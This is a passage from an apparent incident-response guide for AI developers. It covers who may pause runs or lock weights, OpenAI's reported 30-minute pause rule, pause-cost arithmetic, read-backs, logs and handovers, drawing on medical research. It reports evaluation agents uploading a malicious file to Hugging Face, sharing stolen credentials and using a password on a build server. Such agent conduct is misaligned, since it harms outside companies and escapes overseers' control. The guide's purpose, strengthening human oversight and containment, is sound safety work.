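PagerDuty's commander both coordinates and decides. This suits an outage, because everyone wants the service back and the commander can choose how to restore it. When a team suspects that a model is dangerous, the people involved may disagree about the goal, and some decisions affect other companies or the public. Someone who is good at keeping track of ten tasks may not be the right person to judge whether a model is safe to run again. If someone else has the right to decide, the commander is responsible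 for making sure that they have the facts and decide in time.

The decision rights that OpenAI is clarifying also cover warnings to affected parties, but the company has not published the names or ranks that go with each decision. A smaller developer might start with something like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | The on-call responder or the run's owner, alone | A reasonable suspicion |
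| Revoke passwords or isolate a system | The security engineer on duty, alone | Signs that an agent has access it should not have |
| Lock the weights | The head of security or the head of safety, alone | Reason to think that pausing one run will not contain the model |
| Restart | An executive, with the head of safety's written agreement | An explanation of the behaviour and a remedy for it |

Pausing a run requires little authority because it is usually easy to undo. If a responder has to find an executive first, the model keeps working while they search. The run's owner can pause it but can't veto someone else's decision to pause it, because the owner has the most to lose from a pause.

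Locking a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, prevents anyone from loading or copying them. This disrupts everyone who uses the model, so it needs more authority than pausing one run. It also prevents problems that a pause would not, such as a colleague starting another copy for an unrelated experiment. Locking does not stop copies that are already running, so responders still have to find those. OpenAI was shutting down a forgotten checkpoint ten days after its July alert.

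Restarting should be harder than stopping, because the team can no longer say it didn't know about the danger. An adequate explanation of the incident has to cover the model as well as the weakness it used. OpenAI repaired only the weakness before its restart on 7 July.

Each person with the right to make a decision also needs a named substitute, because clear rules don't help if nobody is available to use them. If the head of safety is asleep in London and doesn't answer within ten minutes, the right might pass to a deputy in San Francisco.

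### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under a pause-by-default rule, activity stops unless responders show within a set time that the alarm is false. OpenAI adopted one after the Hugging Face breach. Its programs for monitoring models' reasoning now alert security and research staff, with the goal of notifying them within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they are paged and cannot "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

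The rule's main advantage is that uncertainty leads to a pause, and anyone who wants the run to continue has to provide the evidence. NASA's engineers faced the reverse with Columbia. Under this rule, a tired responder at five in the morning doesn't have to persuade anyone that a model is dangerous to get the run paused.

The new rule should also make the response faster than it was on 19 July, when responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. Under the new rule, the teams would have had to pause within an hour if the notification had taken its full 30 minutes.

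Even an hour may be too long to investigate before acting. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July and shared working credentials from its systems 29 minutes later. A responder who was alerted when the file was uploaded and investigated for half an hour would have been too late to stop the agents from sharing the credentials.

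OpenAI should also define what counts as a "false" alert, because the word could mean that the reported behaviour never happened or that it happened but was harmless. The scan that on-call staff allowed to continue on 27 June was real, so under the first meaning they would have had to pause the evaluation. Under the second, they could have called the alert false because the agents were taking a hacking test.

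The published wording leaves other gaps. Three teams are "expected" to pause the activity, but OpenAI doesn't say which of them gives the order, so each might wait for the others. The "relevant activity" could be a single run or every use of the model. Nothing stops automatically yet if nobody answers the page, although OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations. It is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. Without such tools, people who decide to pause a model may need hours to find where it is running.

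The changes have continued since August, and on 16 September OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's planned steps good but "prosaic". Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing reasoning of OpenAI's staff applies particularly to the 30-minute rule. If OpenAI hasn't worked out why capable staff thought an evaluation could safely continue, it can't be confident that the next group will reach a different conclusion in half an hour.

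### What a needless pause costs

Whether to pause depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *C* the cost of a needless pause and *L* the loss that a pause would prevent if the danger is real. Pausing wastes (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, while continuing loses *p* × *L*. Pausing is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

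Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each. A four-hour pause then costs $100,000 in idle hardware. If a real danger would cause $20 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. About 8% of the alarms were real in the earlier example of a developer with 109 alarms a month, so that developer should pause for an alarm it cannot explain. For a run ten times as large, the threshold rises to nearly 5%, which is still below 8% but close enough that a developer would want better estimates.

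We can use the same figures to check whether to investigate for 30 minutes before pausing. If eight of 100 alarms are real, pausing immediately would add half an hour of idle time to each of the 92 false alarms, at a total cost of $1.15 million. The eight real incidents could cause $160 million of damage in total. Pausing first is cheaper if more than about 0.7% of that damage would occur in the first half hour. This seems likely, given how quickly the agents moved on 11 July.

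This assumes that engineers can resume a run as soon as they clear an alarm. Suppose instead that any interruption sets the run back four hours, however brief the investigation, and that responders can clear nine out of ten false alarms within 30 minutes. Investigating first would then avoid about 83 needless pauses and save $8.3 million, and the threshold would rise to about 5%. Learning to pause and resume quickly would therefore let a developer be much more cautious.

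All these amounts are invented, and the loss is by far the hardest to estimate. The loss also falls largely on other people. A research team pays for its idle hardware, but Hugging Face bore much of the damage in July. A team that counts only its own costs will pause too rarely, which is a good reason to set the rule in advance and have someone other than the run's owner apply it.

Frequent pauses may still weaken the rule over time. If a team stops work 92 times for nothing, its members will become eager to call alarms false, and half an hour is long enough to think of an innocent explanation. The developer could ask a second person to check a sample of the alarms that responders dismissed and see how many of the explanations were correct.

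### Reporting deadlines and the liaison

Legal deadlines are a strong reason to appoint a liaison at the start of an incident, before anyone knows whether a report will be necessary. California's SB 53 counts its deadlines from the discovery of a critical safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the accompanying voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved. These periods begin at different moments, and the reports go to different authorities. A technical lead trying to find every copy of a model is unlikely to notice that a reporting period has started. The liaison can record when the team learned each important fact, ask a lawyer which deadlines apply and send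 a first report while the investigation continues. The liaison can also contact any company whose systems or passwords appear in the evidence, which is how OpenAI eventually discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach.

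## Closed-loop communication

In closed-loop communication, the sender makes a request to a named person, who repeats it back, and the sender confirms that the repetition is right. Many versions add a report when the task is done. An incident commander who writes "Ben, pause eval 212 and tell me when it has stopped" has given the task to one person, but doesn't know whether Ben has seen the message or is about to pause the right job until Ben repeats the request.

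### What each step catches

Suppose an evaluation and a training job are both numbered 212, and the commander wants Ben to pause only the evaluation. The wording below is invented.

| Step | Wording | Error it can prevent or reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name the receiver | "Ben" | Nobody acts, because each person expects a colleague to do it |
| Make a specific request | "Please pause evaluation job 212. Leave training job 212 running." | The receiver misunderstands |
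| Read it back | "Pausing evaluation 212 now. Not touching the training job." | The receiver missed the message, misunderstood it or has no permission to act |
| Confirm | "Correct." | The receiver misunderstood, and nobody noticed the wrong read-back |
| Report completion | "Evaluation 212 paused at 14:41. Status page linked." | The receiver agreed but did not act |

The read-back is the most useful step because it can reveal three errors. If Ben says nothing, the commander learns that the message may not have reached him. If he names the wrong job by writing "Pausing training job 212", the commander can stop him. If he lacks permission to pause either job, he has an obvious moment to say so. The loop includes a confirmation because a wrong read-back helps only if the sender checks it.

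Closed-loop communication doesn't help when nobody sends the message. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes reports from staff who discovered critical test results only by phoning the laboratory or looking in the patient's record. In most of those cases, the laboratory had never reported the result. In others, it had called the wrong doctor or number, or the doctor had been slow to respond. Read-backs could have helped with only some of these failures.

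People also use the term without knowing the steps. In *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025) surveyed 33 staff at a British veterinary hospital. Thirty said they understood closed-loop communication, but only four could describe its three parts (request, acknowledgement and confirmation), and five thought it meant asking yes-or-no questions. A team that tells its engineers to "close the loop" should probably write down what the phrase means.

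Researchers disagree about the definition too. Some count any audible repetition as a closed loop, while others require a named receiver or a report of completion, so a hospital that closes 70% of its loops by one definition may do worse than one that closes 25% by another.

### Call-outs and a bare "OK"

A call-out is a statement of important information to the whole team at once, such as "Agents in eval 212 have a working password." It suits facts that everybody needs, and no particular person has to reply. It is a poor way to give an instruction, for the same reason that "can someone check the password?" is. (Some researchers confusingly use "call-out" for the opening message of a loop.)

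Longer call-outs benefit from a fixed order. *Improving team information sharing with a structured call-out in anaesthetic emergencies* (2014) describes a randomised study of SNAPPI, a call-out with six steps: stop, notify, assessment, plan, priorities, invite ideas. An incident commander could post updates in the same order, ending with a question to the people most likely to disagree.

A reply of "OK" acknowledges a message but is not a read-back. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a read-back only if it repeated some of the information in the original message. "Yes" did not qualify, since someone who misunderstood the message can still say it sincerely.

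The Tenerife collision shows that "OK" may not confirm a shared understanding. As one aircraft prepared to take off, its co-pilot read back the route clearance and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller answered "OK" and then told them to stand by, but the plane was already moving, and a simultaneous radio call from the other aircraft made the rest of his message hard to hear. Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling take-off clearance. An AI team could similarly agree that "pause" means freezing a job so that it can resume, and "stop" means ending it.

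There is some evidence that repeating information helps people retain it. In 88 simulated emergencies, researchers recorded how anaesthetists responded when nurses or assistants told them something about the patient. Anaesthetists who read the information back were about eight times as likely to know it afterwards as those who did not respond, and those who replied in some other way were about three times as likely. However, the anaesthetists chose what to read back, and may have repeated facts they were already paying attention to.

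### Do closed loops make teams faster?

*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado et al., 2017) reports that teams completed closed-loop orders "3.6 times sooner" than other orders. El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues reviewed 89 videos of teams treating injured children and identified 387 spoken orders from team leaders, which took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete. Nearly all the orders were audible, but leaders directed only a third of them at a particular person, and teams closed the loop on about a quarter.

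That figure is a hazard ratio, which compares rates rather than times. At any given moment, an unfinished order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 5.3. If the rates stayed constant, an order that took four minutes without closed-loop communication would take just over one minute with it.

The association is strong, but the study did not randomly assign which orders were read back. A nurse who is free and standing next to the drugs may be more likely than a busy one to both reply and act immediately. In that case, closed-loop orders would be carried out faster even if the reply itself made no difference. The type of order could also matter, because Walesby and Fornander both cite evidence that staff use read-backs more for drugs than for other tasks. El-Shafy and colleagues write that closed loops prevent medical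 errors, but they measured speed rather than errors.

In a simulation, the effect of closed-loop communication on decision speed seemed to depend on who started the loop. *Trauma teams and time to early management* (Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2016) measured how long 16 teams of six took to decide on surgery for a mannequin with severe internal bleeding. Loops started by the leader were associated with quicker decisions (hazard ratio 3.88), while loops started by other members (0.23) and a larger number of opening messages from members (0.82) were associated with slower ones.

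Härgestam and colleagues suggest that too many messages from members may overload the team. This is plausible, but a team that is confused about what to do will also talk more, so the slow decisions may have caused the extra messages. The estimates are also imprecise. Only eight of the teams decided on surgery within the 15 minutes available, and the confidence interval for leaders' loops ran from 1.02 to 14.69. The fastest team decided in just under four minutes and completed a single loop. Two teams that turned about a third of their opening messages into complete loops never reached a decision.

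### How often teams use them

Closed loops are rare in real emergencies, even though hospitals teach them. Fornander and colleagues transcribed four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital and classified more than 4,000 utterances. Teams answered the same kind of page and worked in the same room in both settings, but only 3.6% of utterances in the real cases belonged to a closed loop, compared with 7.7% in the simulations.

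These percentages can be misleading because most talk in an emergency consists of questions, answers and comments that don't call for a loop. Instructions are a better basis for comparison. In the real cases, staff gave 278 instructions, but only 13 of their task-related utterances were part of a loop, so they closed the loop on at most about 5% of instructions. In the simulations, the maximum was 43 out of 190, or 23%.

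One explanation for the difference is that people in a simulation know an instructor is watching and do what the course taught them. Another is that the simulated patients were generally sicker and needed more drugs and procedures. Fornander and colleagues had only eight cases, too few to separate these explanations. If the first explanation is right, an AI team that uses perfect loops in a drill shouldn't assume it will use them in a real incident.

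The teams may have communicated well despite the low numbers. People in the same room can see a colleague pick up the right syringe, and the most common type of utterance in the real cases was a short confirmation such as "yes" or "OK". Fornander and colleagues did not examine whether teams that used fewer loops made more mistakes.

Two randomised trials tested whether blindfolding the team leader during practice helps teach closed-loop communication. A leader who cannot see has to ask people by name and wait for them to answer.

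| | Walesby and colleagues | Buyck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 veterinary teams of four | 12 children's emergency teams of four |
| Blindfolded practice | One scenario | Three scenarios |
| Complete loops | 9.5 per scenario with blindfold training, 6.5 without | No significant difference in improvement |
| Incomplete loops | 8 with, 6 without | Fell by 2 with, no change without |
| Speed of starting resuscitation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

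*Effects of Blindfold on Leadership in Pediatric Resuscitation Simulation* (Buyck, Manzano and colleagues, 2019) mainly studied leadership. Leadership scores improved by 11.4% in the blindfold group and 5.4% in the other, but the blindfold group started with lower scores and so had more room to improve. The trials' results on closed-loop communication may also differ partly because they counted different things. Buyck and colleagues required a report that the task was complete, while Walesby and colleagues required the sender to confirm the receiver's acknowledgement.

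Both trials tested people only immediately after the training, and neither measured errors. They included 22 teams in total and offer little more than an idea for an inexpensive drill. Engineers in a chat channel already can't see whether a colleague has begun a task, much as if they were blindfolded.

### Errors caught on the telephone

The best evidence that read-backs catch errors comes from hospital laboratories, where staff telephone doctors and nurses with urgent results. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a test at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff asked whoever answered the phone to repeat the message, and found 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. Asking for and hearing the read-back took 12.8 seconds on average.

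The calls therefore took about three hours longer in total, or six minutes for each error corrected. That time is well spent if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment. Barenfanger and colleagues do not show how many would have, and a doctor might have noticed an implausible result anyway. The count of errors that read-backs caught also does not show how many they missed.

Error rates vary considerably between hospitals. Over one month at Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa, read-backs revealed errors in 10.8% of 472 calls. Nearly two thirds of the errors were in the patient's folder number, and about 6% were in the patient's name. Long identifiers are easy to get wrong, which is a reason to take particular care with job numbers and the names of saved models.

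Teams also correct many misunderstandings without a formal loop. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation* (Alberto, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) analyzed videos of 26 teams treating children with head injuries and found 104 occasions, about four per child, when someone communicated inadequately and had to clarify. Each caused a delay of less than a minute, and the reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low. But this category includes only communication that someone clarified. A misunderstanding that nobody noticed would be more dangerous and much harder to see on video.

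### What a read-back is worth

Even a low error rate adds up over a long incident. Suppose a team gives 50 instructions and receivers misunderstand 2% of them. If the misunderstandings are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If read-backs catch 80% of misunderstandings, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

At 12.8 seconds each, the 50 read-backs would take nearly 11 minutes and prevent an average of 0.8 errors, which is about 13 minutes per error prevented. That is worthwhile if the error would have left a dangerous model running, but not if it would have put a file in the wrong folder.

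Reading back only the riskiest instructions takes much less time than reading back all 50. If ten could do serious damage, reading those back takes about two minutes and cuts the chance of misunderstanding at least one of the ten from 18% to 4%.

The 2% and 80% figures are invented, and real misunderstandings are unlikely to be independent. For example, an engineer who has confused two computing clusters might get every instruction about them wrong. If errors come in groups of five, the team still makes an average of one error per incident, but the chance of making any is only about 18% without read-backs. Read-backs would help a great deal if the sender knew which cluster was which, since one correction could prevent the other four errors. If the sender had made the same mistake, the read-backs would sound right and neither person would notice.

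### Repeating a bad instruction perfectly

A read-back can confirm that the receiver understood an instruction, but the instruction may still be wrong or incomplete. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied an American trauma centre where a female patient had received the wrong type of blood. Staff repeated back 73.5% of the drug orders that an observer recorded, but only 14.1% of the orders specified the drug, the dose and how to give it.

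Orders for blood were worse. None of the 21 specified both the product and the blood type, yet staff repeated back 13 of them. More than half specified neither, so a nurse could repeat an order such as "Hang a unit of blood" word for word and still hang the wrong bag.

Ryan and colleagues used a convenience sample, recording only the cases an observer could attend. The orders may also have been less dangerous than they sound, because an experienced pharmacist at the bedside often knows the usual dose. But AI teams have fewer standard procedures to help the receiver work out missing details. "Lock the weights" could refer to one saved model or an entire family, and the receiver may never have locked weights before.

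A team could agree on what a complete instruction contains. An instruction to pause a job, for example, might contain the job's full identifier, the machines it runs on and anything that should keep running. If the sender leaves one of these out, the receiver asks for it before reading the instruction back.

Giving a reason also helps the receiver notice a mistake. If the commander writes "Pause evaluation 212, because its agents are sharing a password", Ben can reply that the agents in evaluation 213 are doing the same thing. Without the reason, he would not know that evaluation 213 is relevant.

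Closed-loop communication can also give people a chance to disagree. In a scene from *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a medical student leading a simulated emergency asked how often to give adrenaline. One nursing student suggested every three to five minutes, and another pointed out that it was too soon for the next dose. The leader replied that they were only preparing it. The exchange was more a negotiation than a read-back, and it worked because the nursing students were willing to question the leader.

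A team that only repeats instructions back will miss mistakes in the instructions themselves. A colleague could have accurately read back the on-call advice given at OpenAI on 27 June, and the ExploitGym evaluation would still have continued.

### When loops become a burden

A loop with all five steps takes at least four messages: the request, the read-back, the confirmation and the report of completion. Fifty instructions would produce at least 200 messages. The overloaded commander in the earlier example took three minutes to deal with each message, so confirmations and completion reports could easily make the queue longer. Everyone else in the channel would also have to find the important messages among the routine ones.

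Fornander and colleagues raise a similar concern about strict rituals in medicine. They cite a study of obstetric teams in which the best performers used a shorter form of closed loop than textbooks recommend. Alexandrino and colleagues compare communication to a drug that needs the right timing and dose. They advise interrupting a surgeon or anaesthetist during delicate work only with information that would change the plan. The idea comes from aviation's "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits conversation during critical moments of a flight.

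A sensible compromise is to use the full loop for actions that would be hard to undo or dangerous to get wrong, such as locking a model's weights, deleting files or restarting an evaluation. A thumbs-up is enough for a request to find an old transcript.

When pausing a run, speed matters more than perfect communication. A spoken confirmation takes a second or two, but in a chat channel Ben might wait ten minutes for the commander to write "Correct". Because he can usually resume a paused run, he should post his read-back and pause immediately. If he has chosen the wrong job, the commander can tell him afterwards. Before deleting anything, though, he should wait for the commander's confirmation.

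### Acknowledgement in text

Typed instructions can't be misheard, so the main risks in a chat channel are that nobody reads the message or that the reader misunderstands it. A read-back therefore has a slightly different purpose in chat than in speech, which is to show the sender how the receiver interpreted the message.

*Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* (van Peppen, Faber and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of closed-loop communication in text. It analysed chats among 144 medical students and 24 teamwork experts, most of whom were trainee anaesthetists. Groups of four played a doctor, a nurse, a medical student and a student nurse treating a virtual patient. Each player received different information and could share it only by typing, in private chats or in a group chat with a time limit. The patient got worse if players failed to share something important.

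Receivers usually confirmed requests, with replies such as "Yes, I'll do the urine test." The experts were more likely than the students to repeat what they had agreed to do. But even among experts, the person who made the request seldom acknowledged the reply, and players often did not say when they had finished a task.

van Peppen and colleagues think this was partly because of the game's design. Messages stayed in the chat and completed tasks stayed visible on the screen, so players had less need to confirm or report anything. This seems right, and it suggests that a shared display of which jobs are running could replace some completion reports in an AI team. The study gives no counts of complete and incomplete loops, however, and did not test whether groups that skipped steps made more mistakes. An AI incident may also involve several tools, in which case the chat would not show that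 a job had stopped.

Chat software offers many signals that look like acknowledgement. Alexandrino and colleagues point out that WhatsApp marks a message as sent, received and seen, but the sender can't be sure anyone has understood it until someone replies. No published study appears to have compared these signals during emergencies, so the table below is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

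| Signal | What the sender learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read receipt | Someone opened the conversation | Whether they read or understood the message |
| Thumbs-up | A particular person responded | Whether they mean "seen", "agreed", "doing it" or "done" |
| "OK" | The receiver probably intends to act | Which job they have in mind |
| Pasted copy of the instruction | The receiver found the message | Whether they thought about it |
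| Instruction restated with job details | How the receiver understood it | Whether they will carry it out |
| "Done" | The receiver believes the task is finished | Whether it worked |
| Link to the job's status page | The state of that job | Whether other copies are running |

Mentioning someone by name in a chat usually sends them a notification, so it can serve the same purpose as calling out "Ben" across a room. Mentioning the whole channel doesn't single anyone out. Even a personal mention won't reach someone who is asleep or has muted the channel, so the commander needs a time limit. If Ben hasn't read back an urgent request within two minutes, the commander could phone him and, if he doesn't answer, give the task to his substitute. The commander should then tell Ben in the channel that the task has been reassigned, because otherwise Ben may wake up and do it again.

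A team can make emoji reactions more informative by agreeing on their meanings. A pair of eyes might mean "I've seen this", a raised hand "I'm doing it" and a tick "I've finished". This saves typing and keeps the channel readable. But an emoji doesn't repeat the instruction, so it can't reveal that the person who reacted has misunderstood it. Reactions are also easy to miss, because many people don't receive a notification when someone adds one.

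Restating an instruction in text takes more thought than repeating it aloud. Ben can paste "pause evaluation job 212" into his reply without checking which job it refers to. If he looks up the job and writes "Pausing evaluation 212, 40 agents, started 09:15 by Chloe", the commander can check several details, any of which might show that Ben has found the wrong run.

The completion report should include evidence, because "done" may mean only that Ben clicked a button. A link to the status page lets the commander see that the job has paused, provided the page comes from a system that the suspected model cannot alter.

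Proving that nothing is running anywhere is harder than proving that one job has paused. OpenAI's report of 23 July, which overlooked a checkpoint, would have been more useful if it had listed the systems staff had searched and when. A colleague who knew of another place where the models could run might then have noticed that it was missing.

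## Incident logs, handovers and checklists

A chat channel is a poor record of an incident because it keeps everything that responders write. If 50 instructions produce 200 messages, an engineer who joins after two hours has to read every message to learn that agents in eval 212 had a password and that Ben has paused the evaluation. The scribe keeps a separate, much shorter incident log.

### A poor log entry and a better one

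Suppose the scribe writes: "2.50pm: 212 agents hacking the build server. Chloe is on it." A reader in another country doesn't know which 2.50 this means. "Hacking" is a conclusion, and nobody can tell what Chloe saw, how sure she is or what she is doing about it. A better entry would keep these things apart:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:52 UTC. The log-in described below happened at 14:37 UTC. |
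| Observation | Someone logged in to the build server with the password from the agents' shared file. |
| Source | Chloe, from the server's access records. Saved copy linked. |
| Interpretation | An agent in eval 212 used the password. The engineer who owns the account could also have logged in as usual. |
| Confidence | Near certain that the log-in happened. About 70% that an agent made it. |
| Decision | Revoke the password now, without waiting to find out who used it. |
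| Owner | Priya. Next report by 15:05 UTC. |

The interpretation has its own line because it may be wrong. If the team learns that the engineer did log in, it can withdraw the interpretation and still rely on the observation. With the original entry, an executive could easily tell customers that a model had hacked a server, and nobody could check the claim without finding Chloe.

The entry gives two times because the team learned of the log-in 15 minutes after it happened. The gap shows how quickly the team notices events, and a lawyer may need both times to work out when a reporting deadline began.

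A percentage is better than a word such as "likely", which people interpret very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

When the scribe finds a mistake, they should add a correction and leave the old entry unchanged. Reviewers will then know what the team believed when it acted. Outsiders reviewing OpenAI's decision of 27 June would learn a lot from one line giving the on-call staff's reason for it.

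*Getting ON-TRAC* (Mommers, Wulterkens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared board for hospital teams treating cardiac arrests, with sections for timings, the patient's history, treatments given, possible diagnoses and a quick review. The list of possible diagnoses would be particularly useful to an AI team because it keeps less popular explanations visible. After a year, staff rated the board's effect on documentation at 4.25 out of 5 and on communication at 3.82. The ratings come from staff who chose to answer a survey, and the study did not measure whether patients did better. In earlier simulations, some teams with a shared screen became less aware of the situation because they focused on the screen.

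### Fixation on the first explanation

Fixation means settling on an early explanation and interpreting later evidence to fit it. In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, Semmer, Gurtner and colleagues (2009) gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated patient with some symptoms that suggested the wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis on their own, eight found it with help and six missed it. The patient's two lungs sounded identical, but some physicians heard the difference between them that the wrong diagnosis would have caused.

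Physicians also often read vital information in a patient's chart without mentioning it, so their colleagues assumed the chart contained nothing important. An AI team could make the same mistake if Chloe opens 40 transcripts and posts nothing. Her teammates would assume the transcripts were harmless, although she might have read only three before a phone call interrupted her. The log should therefore record what people have checked, including searches that found nothing.

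Semmer and colleagues found that groups were more likely to reach the right diagnosis if they explained their reasoning and "talked to the room", which means telling everyone what you have noticed or think. They had also expected groups that considered more information to do better, but the results did not support this. So collecting more transcripts may not help an AI team that is stuck on the wrong explanation.

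Talking more isn't enough either. In *Monitoring and talking to the room* (2014), Kolbe, Grote and colleagues observed 27 teams as they anaesthetised real patients. The better teams talked to the room no more often than the others, but when one person did, the remark tended to be followed by more such remarks rather than by an instruction.

In *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) studied 12 teams of fire, police and medical officers during a three-hour exercise at the Port of Rotterdam. The teams dealt with a road accident involving leaking chemicals. While making decisions, members of highly rated teams followed a colleague's interpretation with one of their own nearly three times as often as members of lower-rated teams. The amount of information shared did not distinguish the two groups. Almost nobody in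 any team talked about what might happen next.

Both studies are observational, so skilled teams may have had better conversations because they understood the situation. Still, the results give some reason to think that a fact is more useful if somebody responds by explaining what it might mean. The trauma teams that Fornander and colleagues recorded did this less often than they stated plain facts. In real cases, 20% of the information addressed to the whole room was unprompted facts, while 15% reviewed what the team had done and 7% assessed the overall situation. Fornander and colleagues suggest that plain facts may be enough when everyone is following the same procedure, but that a team also needs these reviews and assessments when it has to work out what is wrong. If so, AI teams need reviews and assessments more than trauma teams do.

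### Recaps on a timer

A recap is a short pause in which someone tells the whole team what it knows, what it thinks and what it will do next. The team should schedule recaps in advance, since people who are fixated on an explanation feel no need to reconsider it.

Some arithmetic shows why looking at all the evidence together can help. Suppose responders start out 90% sure that an alert is harmless. Over the next hour they learn three odd facts, each of which is three times as likely if the model is dangerous. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and any one of the facts raises them to 3 to 9. This leaves a 75% chance that the alert is harmless. A team that considers each fact separately, starting from 90% each time, will probably dismiss all three. Taken together, they change the odds to

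(1 / 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

or 3 to 1 in favour of danger, which leaves only a 25% chance that the alert is harmless. This assumes that the facts are independent of one another. Three alerts about the same log-in would count as one.

For eval 212, the incident commander might post: "This is the 15:15 UTC recap. Agents shared a password, and someone used it on the build server. We think it was an agent, but it could have been the account's owner, so Priya is asking her. If it was an agent, it may have left files that another job will run. Chloe, you've read the most transcripts. What doesn't fit?" The recap includes a prediction because teams seldom make one unprompted.

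Meetings held every half hour during an incident should be short, because long ones would probably do more harm than good. Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004), in *Effects of adaptive behaviors and shared mental models on control crew performance*, studied 14 crews in nuclear power plant control rooms. Good and poor crews behaved much alike during monitoring and routine work, but in unusual situations they differed in how they collected information and built a common understanding. However, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009), in *The benefits of flexible team interaction during crises*, found that the better of 14 crews had shorter and simpler exchanges, with fewer people in each, during a simulated crisis. They also had fewer recurring patterns of exchange, but with so few crews this difference could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

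The best evidence on recaps comes from surgery. *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes* (Tschan, Keller and colleagues, 2021) examined a briefing called StOP? in four Swiss surgical departments. At a natural break in the operation, the surgeon told everyone its status, the next objectives and possible problems, then invited questions. The study compared outcomes for 8,256 patients in the nine months before the departments introduced the briefing and the nine months after. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, and unplanned repeat operations from 6.4% to 4.8%.

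After adjustment for differences between patients, that is about one fewer death per 185 operations. A briefing takes 30 to 90 seconds, so if it caused the whole improvement, saving one life would take less than five hours of briefings. There are good reasons to be cautious about so large a benefit from so little time. Infections, which Tschan and colleagues had chosen as their main outcome, hardly changed (9.8% before and 9.6% after). The study had no comparison hospitals over the same period, and staff documented a briefing in only 61% of operations. Tschan and colleagues conclude that the briefings "improve patient outcomes", which is a stronger claim than the design supports. The *StOP?* page of DCR - CIU, a clinical research unit at the University of Bern, describes a randomised trial intended to recruit 400 surgeons, which should give a much better answer.

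StOP? is also meant mainly for ordinary operations. None of these studies tested whether a scheduled recap can correct a team that has already fixated on the wrong explanation.

### Structured handover and the I-PASS study

A handover transfers responsibility and information from one person or shift to the next. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of a night shift as particularly risky, because the doctor takes on more patients, knows few of them and has less supervision. A responder in another time zone is in a similar position, taking over an unfamiliar incident as the people who know the model go offline.

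Small losses at each handover add up. If a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each spoken handover, and a team hands over three times a day, the chance that it survives four days is

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

A log prevents much of this loss, provided the new shift reads it.

A structured handover covers the same points in the same order every time. I-PASS, the best-studied format, has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the person taking over summarises what they heard, which is a longer form of read-back.

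*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the I-PASS handover program with trainee doctors in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. Each unit counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted again at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
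|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that did not result from error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

After a change in how people talked during handovers, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4). Harm not caused by error hardly changed, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat.

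The weak point is again the lack of a comparison group, since a unit that was improving for other reasons would also have had fewer errors and less preventable harm. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions. The largest drop at any site was from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that site, the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

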